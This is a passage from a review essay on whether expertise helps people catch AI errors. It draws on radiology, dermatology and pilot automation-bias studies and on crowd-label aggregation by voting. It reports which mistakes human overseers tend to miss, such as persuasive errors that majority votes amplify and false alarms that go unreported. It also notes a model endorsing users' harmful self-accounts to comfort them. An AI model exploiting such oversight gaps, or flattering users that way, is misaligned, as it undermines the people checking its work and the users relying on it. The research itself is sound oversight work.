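| Doctors, up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 1.2 | 45% | 50% |
| Doctors, 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 1.1 | 48% | 57% |
| Doctors, 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 0.9 | 53% | 60% |

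Every column improves steadily with experience, but wrong suggestions still misled the most experienced doctors. Their accuracy on the three pictures fell by 20 points, compared with 15 to 18 points in the other groups. Hedman and colleagues take a ratio below 1 to mean that these doctors were not misled, but their ratio of 0.9 means that nine answers went wrong for every ten that did not change.

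They still did best mostly because they started with more right answers. If the wrong advice had swayed them as easily as it swayed the students, they would still have got about 30% of these pictures right, compared with the students' 17%. Being harder to sway added only about six percentage points. So an employer can learn a good deal about a checker by testing how often they get the task right without AI.

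### Better judgment or more stubbornness?

A checker can catch more errors by distinguishing them better from correct output (greater sensitivity, d′) or just by flagging more readily (a lower criterion, c), which also produces more false alarms. The case for hiring the most skilled person is much stronger if skill raises sensitivity.

The Swedish results suggest that skill does improve error-catching, because the experienced doctors were better at keeping right answers and also more willing to give up wrong ones. Someone who was merely stubborn would keep the right answers but also the wrong ones.

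In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) found something similar with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who looked for injuries and disease in X-rays of arms and hands. The AI was a real system, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. After seeing its verdict, the students said they had changed their minds 32.7% of the time and the qualified radiographers 19.3%. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and the radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, the students gained 13.0 points and the radiographers 14.7. The radiographers seem to have been better at judging when to change their minds. However, each person saw only three examinations, and the differences in accuracy between the two groups were not statistically significant.

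The clearest sign of better judgment comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Ten residents were early in their training, and ten were advanced and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The early residents chose the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right, but in only 45.3% when it was wrong. The advanced residents' rate fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%. Their odds of following a wrong estimate were about one eleventh of the early residents' odds.

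The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. For correct estimates, the median rating was 5 among advanced residents and 4 among early ones. For wrong estimates, it was 1 among advanced residents and 3 among early ones. The advanced residents were well calibrated, trusting the AI more than early residents did when it was right and much less when it was wrong.

This test was easy in that the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points and nobody had to find anything in an image. A resident who notices that a 20% risk is far too low for an obviously malignant description might still miss a faint lump that the AI has also missed.

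Other results look more like stubbornness than skill at catching errors. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) uses the same measures to compare people without expertise who judged art with professionals who judged skin conditions. Both groups were right about 51% of the time before they saw misleading advice. After they saw it, the art judges' accuracy fell by 17 points and the professionals' by seven. But when the professionals were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the art judges. The groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain these differences. Still, within the art group, the people who did best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was good, as you would expect if people differed mainly in how readily they rejected advice.

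Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports that, among doctors examining patients' food pipes for early signs of cancer, experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a right answer to a wrong one despite a correct suggestion from the AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people without tutoring experience judged whether tutors' responses were correct. The novices followed the AI more when it was wrong, but were more accurate overall because the AI was usually right and the experienced tutors sometimes ignored it.

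Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment does not settle the question. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI's estimate. They measured reliance as the distance a person moved between the two answers, divided by that distance plus the remaining distance from the final answer to the AI's. Someone who first answered 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. The average score was 0.51.

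Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to more than 15. It also fell slightly as people's confidence in their unaided answers rose, as Lee's research would suggest. But their confidence in the answers they gave with the AI's help was higher where they relied on it more. A checker's confidence may therefore come from their own judgment or from the AI's answer, and a questionnaire at the end of the job won't show which.

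Relying less on the AI isn't necessarily better, and in this experiment the AI reduced people's average error. In 38 of the 560 answers given with the AI, a person who had been right at first moved to the wrong side of a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 29 others, a person corrected a mistake with the AI's help. Rosbach and colleagues did not say whether the most experienced people made fewer of the harmful changes or just fewer of the helpful ones.

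Error-catching may therefore improve steadily with skill even if the combined work of person and machine does not. *Algorithm Augmented Work* proposes that the benefit people get from an algorithm first rises with experience in the field, as they learn to judge its advice, and then falls as they grow more reluctant to take it. That reluctance may be tolerable in someone whose only job is to find errors in important work, but it does more harm in someone who has to produce the final answer.

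### How much weight the studies can bear

The experiments with the most striking results used very small groups. In the aneurysm study, each reader judged ten false alarms, so one person could have moved the average of a group of three by up to 33 percentage points. The drop among the moderately experienced radiologists, from 60.0% to 46.7%, was a difference of four ratings out of 30 and was not statistically significant. Only three neuroradiologists were tested, and although their results stayed perfectly steady, another three might well have done worse. The most skilled group in the mammography experiment had five people.

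The Swedish experiment had plenty of people but only three wrong suggestions. Those three pictures were also hard, and people got only 41% of them right without help, compared with 67% of the others. A different three might have given a different slope. The researchers also invented the errors, as in the mammography and breast-imaging experiments, and these may not be the kinds of mistakes that real systems make. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats findings from simulated reading experiments as hypotheses that need further testing. But the aneurysm study used a commercial product's real mistakes and found a result in the same direction.

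Most of the errors were also false alarms. In the aneurysm study, readers only had to dismiss what the AI had marked, which is a different task from finding something it had missed. Several of Kim and colleagues' readers assumed that the makers had tuned the product to miss very little, and they worried little about what it might have missed. The results for breast-imaging residents are somewhat encouraging. When the AI rated a cancer as low risk, early residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, while advanced residents still chose correctly 96% of the time. But the AI had given them an explicit number to disagree with.

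Years of practice are also only a rough measure of skill. On the full set of eardrum pictures, the medical students got 64% right without help, the same as doctors with six to ten years of experience and slightly more than the newest doctors' 61%. The students had all taken a course on ear, nose and throat medicine, whereas a doctor may work for years without looking closely at many ears. Yet the wrong advice misled the students the most. Perhaps the doctors benefited from something else that comes with experience, such as being used to defending a diagnosis, or perhaps the three pictures were particularly hard for students. Grouping people by test scores instead of years of work would test this view more directly.

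A more serious gap is that the least experienced people in all three experiments were medical students or residents, who know far more about disease than most of the public. By Horowitz and Kahn's logic, they might already be the people with a little knowledge. If error-catching got worse between no training and some training, then improved with expertise, these experiments would have shown only the improvement. Rosbach and colleagues' participants were even more experienced, as only two of the 28 reported less than five years of experience, and a straight-line model would not reveal a peak in any case.

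The tutoring study did include people without experience in the job, and they followed wrong advice more than the tutors did. That counts against the idea that complete novices are especially wary, but a comparison of only two groups can't show how people in between would behave. There is also reason to doubt that complete novices, who are missing from the medical studies, would be good checkers in medicine. A person who can't read a mammogram has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. Like Fay in the earlier example, they could reject many of the AI's mistakes only by rejecting its correct suggestions just as often.

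## The view that expertise protects little, or can hurt

On this view, experts fall for a machine's errors almost as readily as anyone else. Airline pilots are highly trained and use automation on every flight, so if expertise stopped people from relying too much on machines, pilots should be among the best protected. Researchers who study them have found less protection than one might hope, and some who study doctors have reached similar conclusions. A few results even suggest that using a machine could hurt the most skilled people most, because they miss problems they would have found alone or ignore the machine when it is right.

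### Pilots, students and divided attention

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, asked professional pilots to fly simulated flights in "glass cockpit" aircraft, where computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots made both omission and commission errors. Making some of them formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Everyone in the experiment was a professional, so it can't show how much worse a novice would have done.

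Skitka's students did badly on a simpler flight task. Only one of the students with an automated aid followed none of its six wrong directives, and 23% of them followed all six. Yet on average they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. This counts against any theory that people rely on a machine too much because they overrate it.

Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, offers a different explanation. It concludes that attention plays a central part in both automation bias and complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Skitka's students, for instance, had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick throughout each flight. The gauges and map that would have exposed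 the aid's mistakes were on the same screen, but checking them meant looking away from the target.

If this is right, skill at reading the gauges helps only when a person looks at them. Parasuraman and Manzey report complacency in experts as well as beginners, and say that simple practice does not overcome it. Experts might still have an advantage, since a pilot who can fly with less effort has more attention left for checking. But in the medical experiments where skill helped most, people judged one case at a time, which is easier than checking a machine while many other patients wait.

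### Why people check a reliable tool less

Long experience with a good tool can also reduce checking, even in someone who remains skilled at the task. Suppose 1% of a tool's outputs are wrong. A person who carefully checks 100 of them has a 37% chance of finding no mistakes (0.99^100). They might reasonably decide to check less, and they would then catch fewer of the mistakes that do occur.

Something similar can happen to a person who still looks at every output. Dana, in the earlier example, had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.68 and a criterion (c) of 0. Given 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, she caught 16 of the errors and wrongly objected to 196 good outputs. Her colleagues would soon complain. If she wanted to make as few mistakes of any kind as possible, the bell-curve model gives her best criterion as

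c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong. Here p is 2%, so c should be 3.89/1.68, or about 2.3. Dana would then catch only one or two of the 20 errors, but she would almost never object to a good output, and her total number of mistakes would fall from 200 to about 19.

She would be as good as before at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Her original criterion of 0 would be the best choice only if a missed error were about 49 times as harmful as a false alarm. Missed errors may well be that harmful in a hospital, but a checker hears about every false alarm straight away and may never hear about an error that got through. Experience could therefore teach even a skilled person to object too rarely.

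Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience would eventually learn from an AI tool's failures. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered. Labels that supposedly came from an AI described half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, because all patients had a 70% chance of recovering with the drug and a 20% chance without it.

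The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. Their treatment choices helped to hide the mistake. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of them got the drug. The labels would seem right to a doctor who looked only at recoveries.

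Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public. The experiment with physicians suggests that being a doctor doesn't make someone much better at learning from experience that a tool is wrong. It doesn't show that task skill is useless, because the disease was invented and the physicians couldn't use their medical knowledge.

### The best readers and the hardest cancers

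Most of the medical studies that favour experts compare people by years of practice. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, used a more direct measure of skill and found a more worrying pattern. They reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with software that marked suspicious areas and once without it. The original researchers had found no significant overall effect of the software, and no evidence that it affected stronger and weaker readers differently.

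Povyakalo and colleagues scored each reader's unaided work as the share of cancers they recalled for further tests minus the share of healthy cases they recalled. A reader who guessed would average 0 and a perfect reader would score 1. The readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers also rated each cancer's difficulty by how many readers had missed it without the software.

| Readers and cancers | Cancers found without the software | Change with the software |
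|---|---|---|
| 44 weaker readers, 45 easier cancers | 89.8% | +1.6 points |
| 6 strongest readers, 15 harder cancers | 40.4% | −14.5 points |

With the software, each of the six strongest readers found about two fewer of the 15 harder cancers. Their detection rate on these cancers fell to about 26%, slightly below the 29.3% that the weaker readers achieved without help. The software may have eliminated the strongest readers' advantage on the cases where a hospital most needs it.

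The software correctly marked only four of the 15 harder cancers, and good readers may have missed some of the others because they searched unmarked areas less carefully than usual (omission errors). But such errors can't explain the largest drop that the statistical model estimated for a reader as good as the best of the 50, which was on moderately difficult cancers that the software had marked correctly.

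The effect may also be smaller than reported. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the dividing line between strong and weak readers after seeing where the software seemed to do harm. That tends to exaggerate a difference, especially with only six people on one side. They also picked the strongest readers by their results without the software, then used the same results as the baseline. Anyone chosen for an unusually good performance will probably do a bit worse next time, with or without software. The researchers think this had little influence, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they found. But the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), so luck may still explain some of the effect.

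In other experiments by the same group, radiologists read a set of mammograms with many cancers that the software had failed to mark properly. They found significantly fewer cancers with the software than without it. This makes the general danger more believable, but it doesn't confirm that the best readers suffer most. Still, skill may protect people much less when the machine has overlooked something than when it raises a false alarm, and most of the experiments that favoured experts tested false alarms.

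### Does experience predict who benefits?

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, tested several ways of presenting AI advice to clinicians, such as showing a probability for each possible diagnosis. Good advice helped non-expert clinicians, but faulty advice could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts. This shows only that expertise protects incompletely, though many people cite it as evidence that expertise doesn't protect. In Dratsch's study, the most experienced radiologists also often erred when the AI did, but far less often than their juniors.

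Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, pose a bigger problem for the idea that skill steadily helps. They studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much AI assistance changed a radiologist's performance. A hospital that used CVs to decide which radiologists should work with the AI would therefore apparently have done little better than choosing at random.

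*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, 34 of which looked at expertise. The results depend on what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | Studies | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in performance with AI | 17 | Similar for experts and non-experts in nine, larger for non-experts in six, larger for experts in two |
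| Agreeing with or following the AI | 11 | Experts did so less in four, no clear relation in seven |
| Attitudes to the AI | 5 | Experts trusted it less or found it less helpful in four, no relation in one |
| Following wrong advice | 2 | Experts did so less in both |

The first two rows support the view that expertise makes little consistent difference. But only the last row is directly about catching errors, and although it has just two studies, both favour the experts. The review also left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, which excluded some of the most striking evidence for skill, including the mammography experiment with 27 participants and the aneurysm experiment with nine. Counting studies this way also treats "no clear relation" as a result, when a study may have had too few experts to find a relation.

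Jackson and colleagues found even less research on clinicians' knowledge of AI. In one study, this knowledge made no difference to performance. In another, clinicians who were more familiar with AI rated the system as more useful but made worse decisions. Horowitz and Kahn worry about people like these, though a single study can't show whether the effect would reverse among people who knew much more about AI.

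### Experts faced with planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested how many errors experts miss by planting some in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each rating, recorded how far they agreed, and could change their own score. In 26 places, the researchers had replaced the AI's score with one at least two points away. They had warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of the scores were fake.

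The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. Four points is the largest error the scale allows, so the experts did not object in almost half of the cases where the AI gave the lowest score to something that deserved the highest, or the reverse.

By the earlier formulas, these rates give a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. The experts could tell wrong scores from correct ones to some extent, but they needed strong evidence before they objected. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and objected to about 29% of the correct scores. They therefore missed some of the errors more because they were reluctant to object than because they couldn't recognize them.

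The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, revising 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a problem without acting on it, but leaving a rating alone is usually the right response to a bad suggestion. Only about one in six of the revisions after planted errors moved towards the false score. The errors did little harm because everyone had already given their own answer. An overseer whose only job was to approve or reject the AI's scores would have let 56% of the planted errors through.

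These people were experts in a fairly weak sense, because the researchers required only a degree and some teaching experience. In one biology video, the narrator placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI correctly flagged this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially right, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. They may have been good at judging teaching without being biologists. The experiment also had no group of non-experts, who might have caught even fewer errors.

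### Rejecting good advice

Experts can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting advice that would have helped them. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* gives unusually detailed counts. Participants judged videos of patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the food pipe that can lead to cancer. They made each judgment with and without AI help. The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of judgments, sorted by expertise below.

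| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 68% | 71% |
| Right with the AI | 75% | 74% |
| Gave up a wrong answer for right advice | 38% (70 of 183) | 28% (16 of 57) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 71% (37 of 52) | 72% (13 of 18) |

The experts started slightly ahead of the non-experts but ended level with them, because they made less use of good advice. They were no better at resisting bad advice. Greater skill should have helped them do both, as it did for the Swedish doctors who looked at eardrums. The experts were also more confident than the non-experts, whatever the quality of their work. In interviews, doctors often couldn't explain why they had ignored the AI, except to say that it "did not feel right".

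The AI was right in 85% of these cases, and doctors using it were right in about 74%, so anyone who had copied its answers would have done better than the average expert. In 16% of all cases, a doctor gave a wrong answer despite correct advice from the AI.

However, the study included only four experts. The earlier finding that experts were more likely to abandon a right answer despite correct advice is based on five decisions by experts and six by non-experts. The experts faced only 18 cases in which they had been right and the AI was wrong, so one different decision would have changed their score by more than five percentage points.

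A much larger experiment found the same reluctance to take advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist took the advice in just 139 of them, leaving 1,245 errors uncorrected. In another 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist switched to the wrong answer in 82.

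More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less. Lower reliance is a good sign if the rejected advice is mainly bad, but the dermatologists as a group didn't seem to judge the advice well. They gave up 14% of their right answers for wrong advice and only 10% of their wrong answers for right advice. On another measure, however, Küper and colleagues found that they relied slightly more on correct advice. The figures match those for the skin professionals in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, so the two papers probably describe the same people and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

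### What an average can hide

People who think skill does protect can reasonably object that some of this evidence relies on overall accuracy or overall agreement with the AI. Both measures combine cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong. If the AI is usually right, even a large difference in how well people catch its errors may barely affect either measure.

Suppose three people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right on 90 of them.

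| Checker | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Agrees with the AI | Right answers | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas (novice) | 88 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 95 | 91 | 3 |
| Karin (expert) | 85 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 89 | 91 | 6 |
| Lars (expert) | 90 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 95 | 95 | 5 |

Karin catches twice as many of the AI's errors as Jonas, but she also rejects a few more of its good suggestions, so the two are equally accurate. Agreement rates, like the switching rates of Ana and Ben, don't show how well someone judges the AI's suggestions. Jonas and Lars agree with the AI equally often, but Lars is better at choosing when to disagree.

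The same thing can happen with real results. In Dratsch's experiment, the most and least experienced groups differed by 26 percentage points in accuracy on the mammograms where the AI was wrong. If the AI had been wrong on only one mammogram in 20, the groups' overall accuracy would have differed by about four points, which ordinary variation between readers could easily hide.

The reply works well against the seven studies in Jackson's review that found no clear relation between expertise and following the AI. It works fairly well against Yu's results, since gaining from AI is not the same as catching its errors. It doesn't work against the Barrett's oesophagus study, which separated right advice from wrong and still found experts no better at resisting the wrong advice, although 18 cases are too few for a firm conclusion. It also doesn't explain why Povyakalo's strongest readers found fewer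 cancers in the harder mammograms with the software than without it.

It also doesn't address the argument about attention. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which time pressure made clinicians' diagnoses worse, but those who had AI help relied on it and did as well as clinicians who weren't rushed. Relying on the AI in a hurry presumably works only when its advice is good. To find out whether skill still protects people when the advice is bad, researchers would have to give equally busy experts and novices the same wrong advice.

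## The view that the mix of people matters more than each person's level

The views described so far all compare individuals, but people who collect labels for training AI systems usually rely on groups. They pay several people to label the same item, for instance to say whether a comment is hateful, and combine the answers. If people make different mistakes, several mediocre checkers can together beat one good one. In that case, an employer should care more about the mix of people in the group than about each person's level.

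Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) reported an early result in favour of this approach in *Cheap and Fast—But Is It Good?* They found that on several language tasks, a few cheap labels from non-experts, taken together, could match an expert's. Much of this labelling now goes to crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms.

### What a vote removes and what it strengthens

The simplest way to combine labels is majority voting, which gives each item the label most people chose. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) show in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* that no other method does better when labelers' errors stay within limits the paper specifies.

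Suppose nine people judge whether an AI's answer is right, and each of them judges correctly 65% of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is correct whenever at least five people are, and the probability of that is the sum of

C(9, k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(9−k)

for k from 5 to 9, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of nine. It comes to about 83%.

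Each person might have only a 40% chance of spotting a persuasive mistake, such as an invented reference in exactly the right format. The same calculation then gives a majority vote about a 27% chance of catching it. The group does worse than one person chosen at random because voting strengthens whatever most people already lean towards.

The next table applies this to a batch in which 10% of the answers contain persuasive mistakes.

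| People voting | Correct on ordinary answers | Correct on persuasive mistakes | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 83% | 27% | 77% |
| 25 | 94% | 15% | 86% |

An employer who looked only at the last column would keep adding people, and more persuasive mistakes would get through each time. In a very large group, overall accuracy would level off at about 90%, because the majority would get nearly every ordinary answer right and nearly every persuasive mistake wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group grows, the share of wrong majority decisions approaches the share of situations in which members are more likely to be wrong than right.

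Even when shared influences are too weak to mislead the majority, they make extra people less useful. If γ is the correlation between votes, n people are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, nine people are worth five, and a thousand are worth about ten.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a real example, although the voters were AI models. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models with the correct answer were often outvoted.

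### Giving reliable people more weight

Majority voting counts everyone equally. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates how reliable each person is from the labels alone:

1. Guess the true answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true and work out each person's error pattern. For people checking AI outputs, the pattern is their catch rate and false alarm rate.
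3. Use the error patterns to recalculate how likely each output is to be wrong, so that reliable people count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Amgad, Atteya and colleagues (2022), in *NuCLS*, used the method to combine labels for cells in images of breast cancer. They gave every participant a starting quality score of 0.7 and ran 70 rounds.

Dana, Eli and Fay from the earlier example show how the weighting works. Suppose the method produces the rates given there and half of the outputs are wrong. Eli objects to an output, while Dana and Fay accept it, so a majority vote would accept it. Eli objects to 50% of wrong outputs and only 5% of correct ones, so his objection multiplies the odds of an error by ten. Dana accepts 20% of wrong outputs and 80% of correct ones, so her approval divides the odds by four. Fay accepts 20% of both, so her vote doesn't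 change the odds. Together, the three votes give odds of 2.5 to 1 that the output is wrong, a probability of about 71%.

The first step is weak because if most people fall for fluent mistakes, the first guess will count those outputs as correct. If one person catches the mistakes, the method will then record their objections as false alarms and give them less weight in the next round, even though they may be the best checker in the group. *JABER* (2026) tries to avoid this by allowing that judges may agree either because the label is correct or because they share a bias. Seeded errors are a simpler safeguard, because whoever planted them knows the right answer.

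*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) calculates the mix of skills a large crowd needs to reach the right answer. If some members are wrong more often than right and the experts are only slightly better than chance, a simple majority vote is guaranteed to converge on the truth only if almost everyone is an expert. A vote that weights people by their skill needs much less expertise, since even someone who is usually wrong provides information once their record is known.

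### Where crowds match experts and where they don't

The best recent evidence for crowds comes from Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*. They ran a contest in which 426 users of a phone app looked for B-lines, bright streaks on lung ultrasound clips that indicate congestion. The app gave people feedback on some clips and counted their votes only while they were getting at least 80% of those clips right, a threshold that 114 people met.

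On 198 test clips, the crowd's majority matched the consensus of six experts 87.9% of the time. Individual experts matched it 85.0% of the time on average, even though their own votes helped form it. When the researchers compared each expert with the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8%, while the crowd scored 87.4%. Using seven votes from qualified people worked almost as well as using all the votes.

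Of the people who qualified, 53% had some medical experience, compared with 45% of all users, so they weren't all novices. They also learned from clips that experts had labeled. Because the experts' consensus was the standard, the crowd couldn't get credit for spotting a mistake that the experts shared. Still, the app selected people by their recent results rather than their credentials, and the selected group did as well as a typical expert.

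Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, found that a crowd could also do well on a task with less clear-cut categories. Crowdworkers decided whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants or merely critical of immigration policy. In a pilot with a single question, people hardly agreed. The researchers then split the question into two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively.

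An expert relabeled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.73. Where the crowd was unanimous, the expert agreed on 96.3%. Kappa averaged 0.65 between the expert and individual crowdworkers, and 0.47 between pairs of crowdworkers. This is what you would expect if individual quirks cancelled out in the majority label. But there was only one expert, and the six crowdworkers had passed a qualification test.

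Results in biomedicine depend partly on who counts as an expert. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) found an advantage in training models on expert labels, whereas an earlier study had found none. It suggests the results differed probably because its experts had advanced medical degrees, while the earlier study's experts were medical students.

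Crowds did much worse at judging empathy. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked three experts and a larger group of crowdworkers to rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The 21 measures included whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions. Median agreement between experts was 0.58 on a weighted kappa, which treats near misses as partial agreement. Between the crowd and the experts, it was only 0.33, although the paper's discussion gives this figure as 0.20.

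More importantly for voting, the crowdworkers mostly erred in the same direction, giving higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 measures. In one conversation the supporter replied that "we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive. One crowdworker agreed, but three others took it as validation, encouragement or understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers gave people credit for meaning well. Averaging their ratings didn't close the gap with the experts, and neither did an hour of training.

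However, it's not clear that the experts were right. On six measures, the crowd's ratings were closer than the experts' to the ratings given by the people who had asked for support. The crowd may therefore be the better judge of whether a reply made someone feel understood, but feeling understood isn't enough to show that the reply followed sound practice.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied a case where that difference could matter. They collected GPT-5.6's replies to people venting or seeking advice on Reddit. Some replies endorsed the person's account of what happened or who was to blame, which may comfort the person but could reinforce a harmful interpretation. Two clinically trained raters coded 60 replies for endorsement and two other kinds of behaviour, and about three members of the public rated each reply. The table compares the public's majority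 vote with cases on which both trained raters agreed. The last two columns apply the earlier formulas to the published rates.

| Behaviour | Caught by the majority | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting the person | 86% | 41% | 1.31 | −0.43 |
| Offering another perspective | 67% | 20% | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| Endorsing the person's account | 60% | 14% | 1.33 | 0.41 |

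The public missed 12 of the 30 endorsements. Yet the sensitivity figures are almost identical, which suggests that these groups could recognize endorsement about as well as comfort but wanted more evidence before reporting it. If so, clearer instructions might help more than better-qualified people. But the numbers are small, and the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40.

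Asking people which replies they liked wouldn't have exposed the problem. The model endorsed more when told to act like a friend than when told to act like a therapist, but the public rated the two kinds of reply about equally helpful.

### Labelers at three levels of skill

Few labeling studies compare three or more levels of skill. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) compared crowdworkers, students and an expert on 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the simple task, the labelers chose the topic of each opinion, such as food or price, and whether it was positive or negative. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named what the reviewer was judging. The researchers combined the crowdworkers' labels by majority vote, and did the same separately for the students. They then trained AI models on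 each group's labels and scored the models out of 100.

On the simple task, one of the best models scored 85.6 with the crowd's labels, 85.7 with the students' and 86.4 with the expert's. On the harder task, the scores were 65.5, 69.3 and 71.5. Crowdworkers often marked too many words or split phrases, and voting can't correct a label if everyone marks something slightly different. The comparison favours the expert, who had helped with the original dataset and revised its labels instead of starting from scratch.

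In *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs* (Multusch, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), five medical students, five junior radiologists and five senior ones outlined structures on 53 chest X-rays. Their outlines were scored against a consensus of three other senior radiologists, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For areas of pneumonia, the students averaged 0.52 and the seniors 0.63. The groups differed far less on easy structures such as the lungs. The juniors usually scored in between, but one ignored the instructions for outlining lungs and did far worse than the others. The researchers thought this might reflect overconfidence. The most experienced reader was only average on most structures.

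Neither study found that the middle group did worst. But the groups differed in task skill, not AI knowledge, and nobody was checking an AI's answers, so the results are little evidence for or against the peak that Horowitz and Kahn found.

The wording of the labels can also change how much skill people need. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists with one to 16 years of experience labeled chest X-rays, and the less experienced ones had trouble with labels that required them to interpret a finding. Labels that only describe what is visible may reduce the effect of experience. Splitting the hate speech question in two probably helped for a similar reason.

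### Labelers who see the AI's answer first

All the voting calculations assume that people choose labels for themselves, but increasingly an AI suggests a label and people only review it.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes to quotes from community discussions. Five people labeled each quote. In the main experiment, the majority labels of people who worked alone had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's labels. In groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was between 81% and 87%. For labels that all five people chose, the overlap was 8% when people worked alone and as much as 38% when they saw the suggestions.

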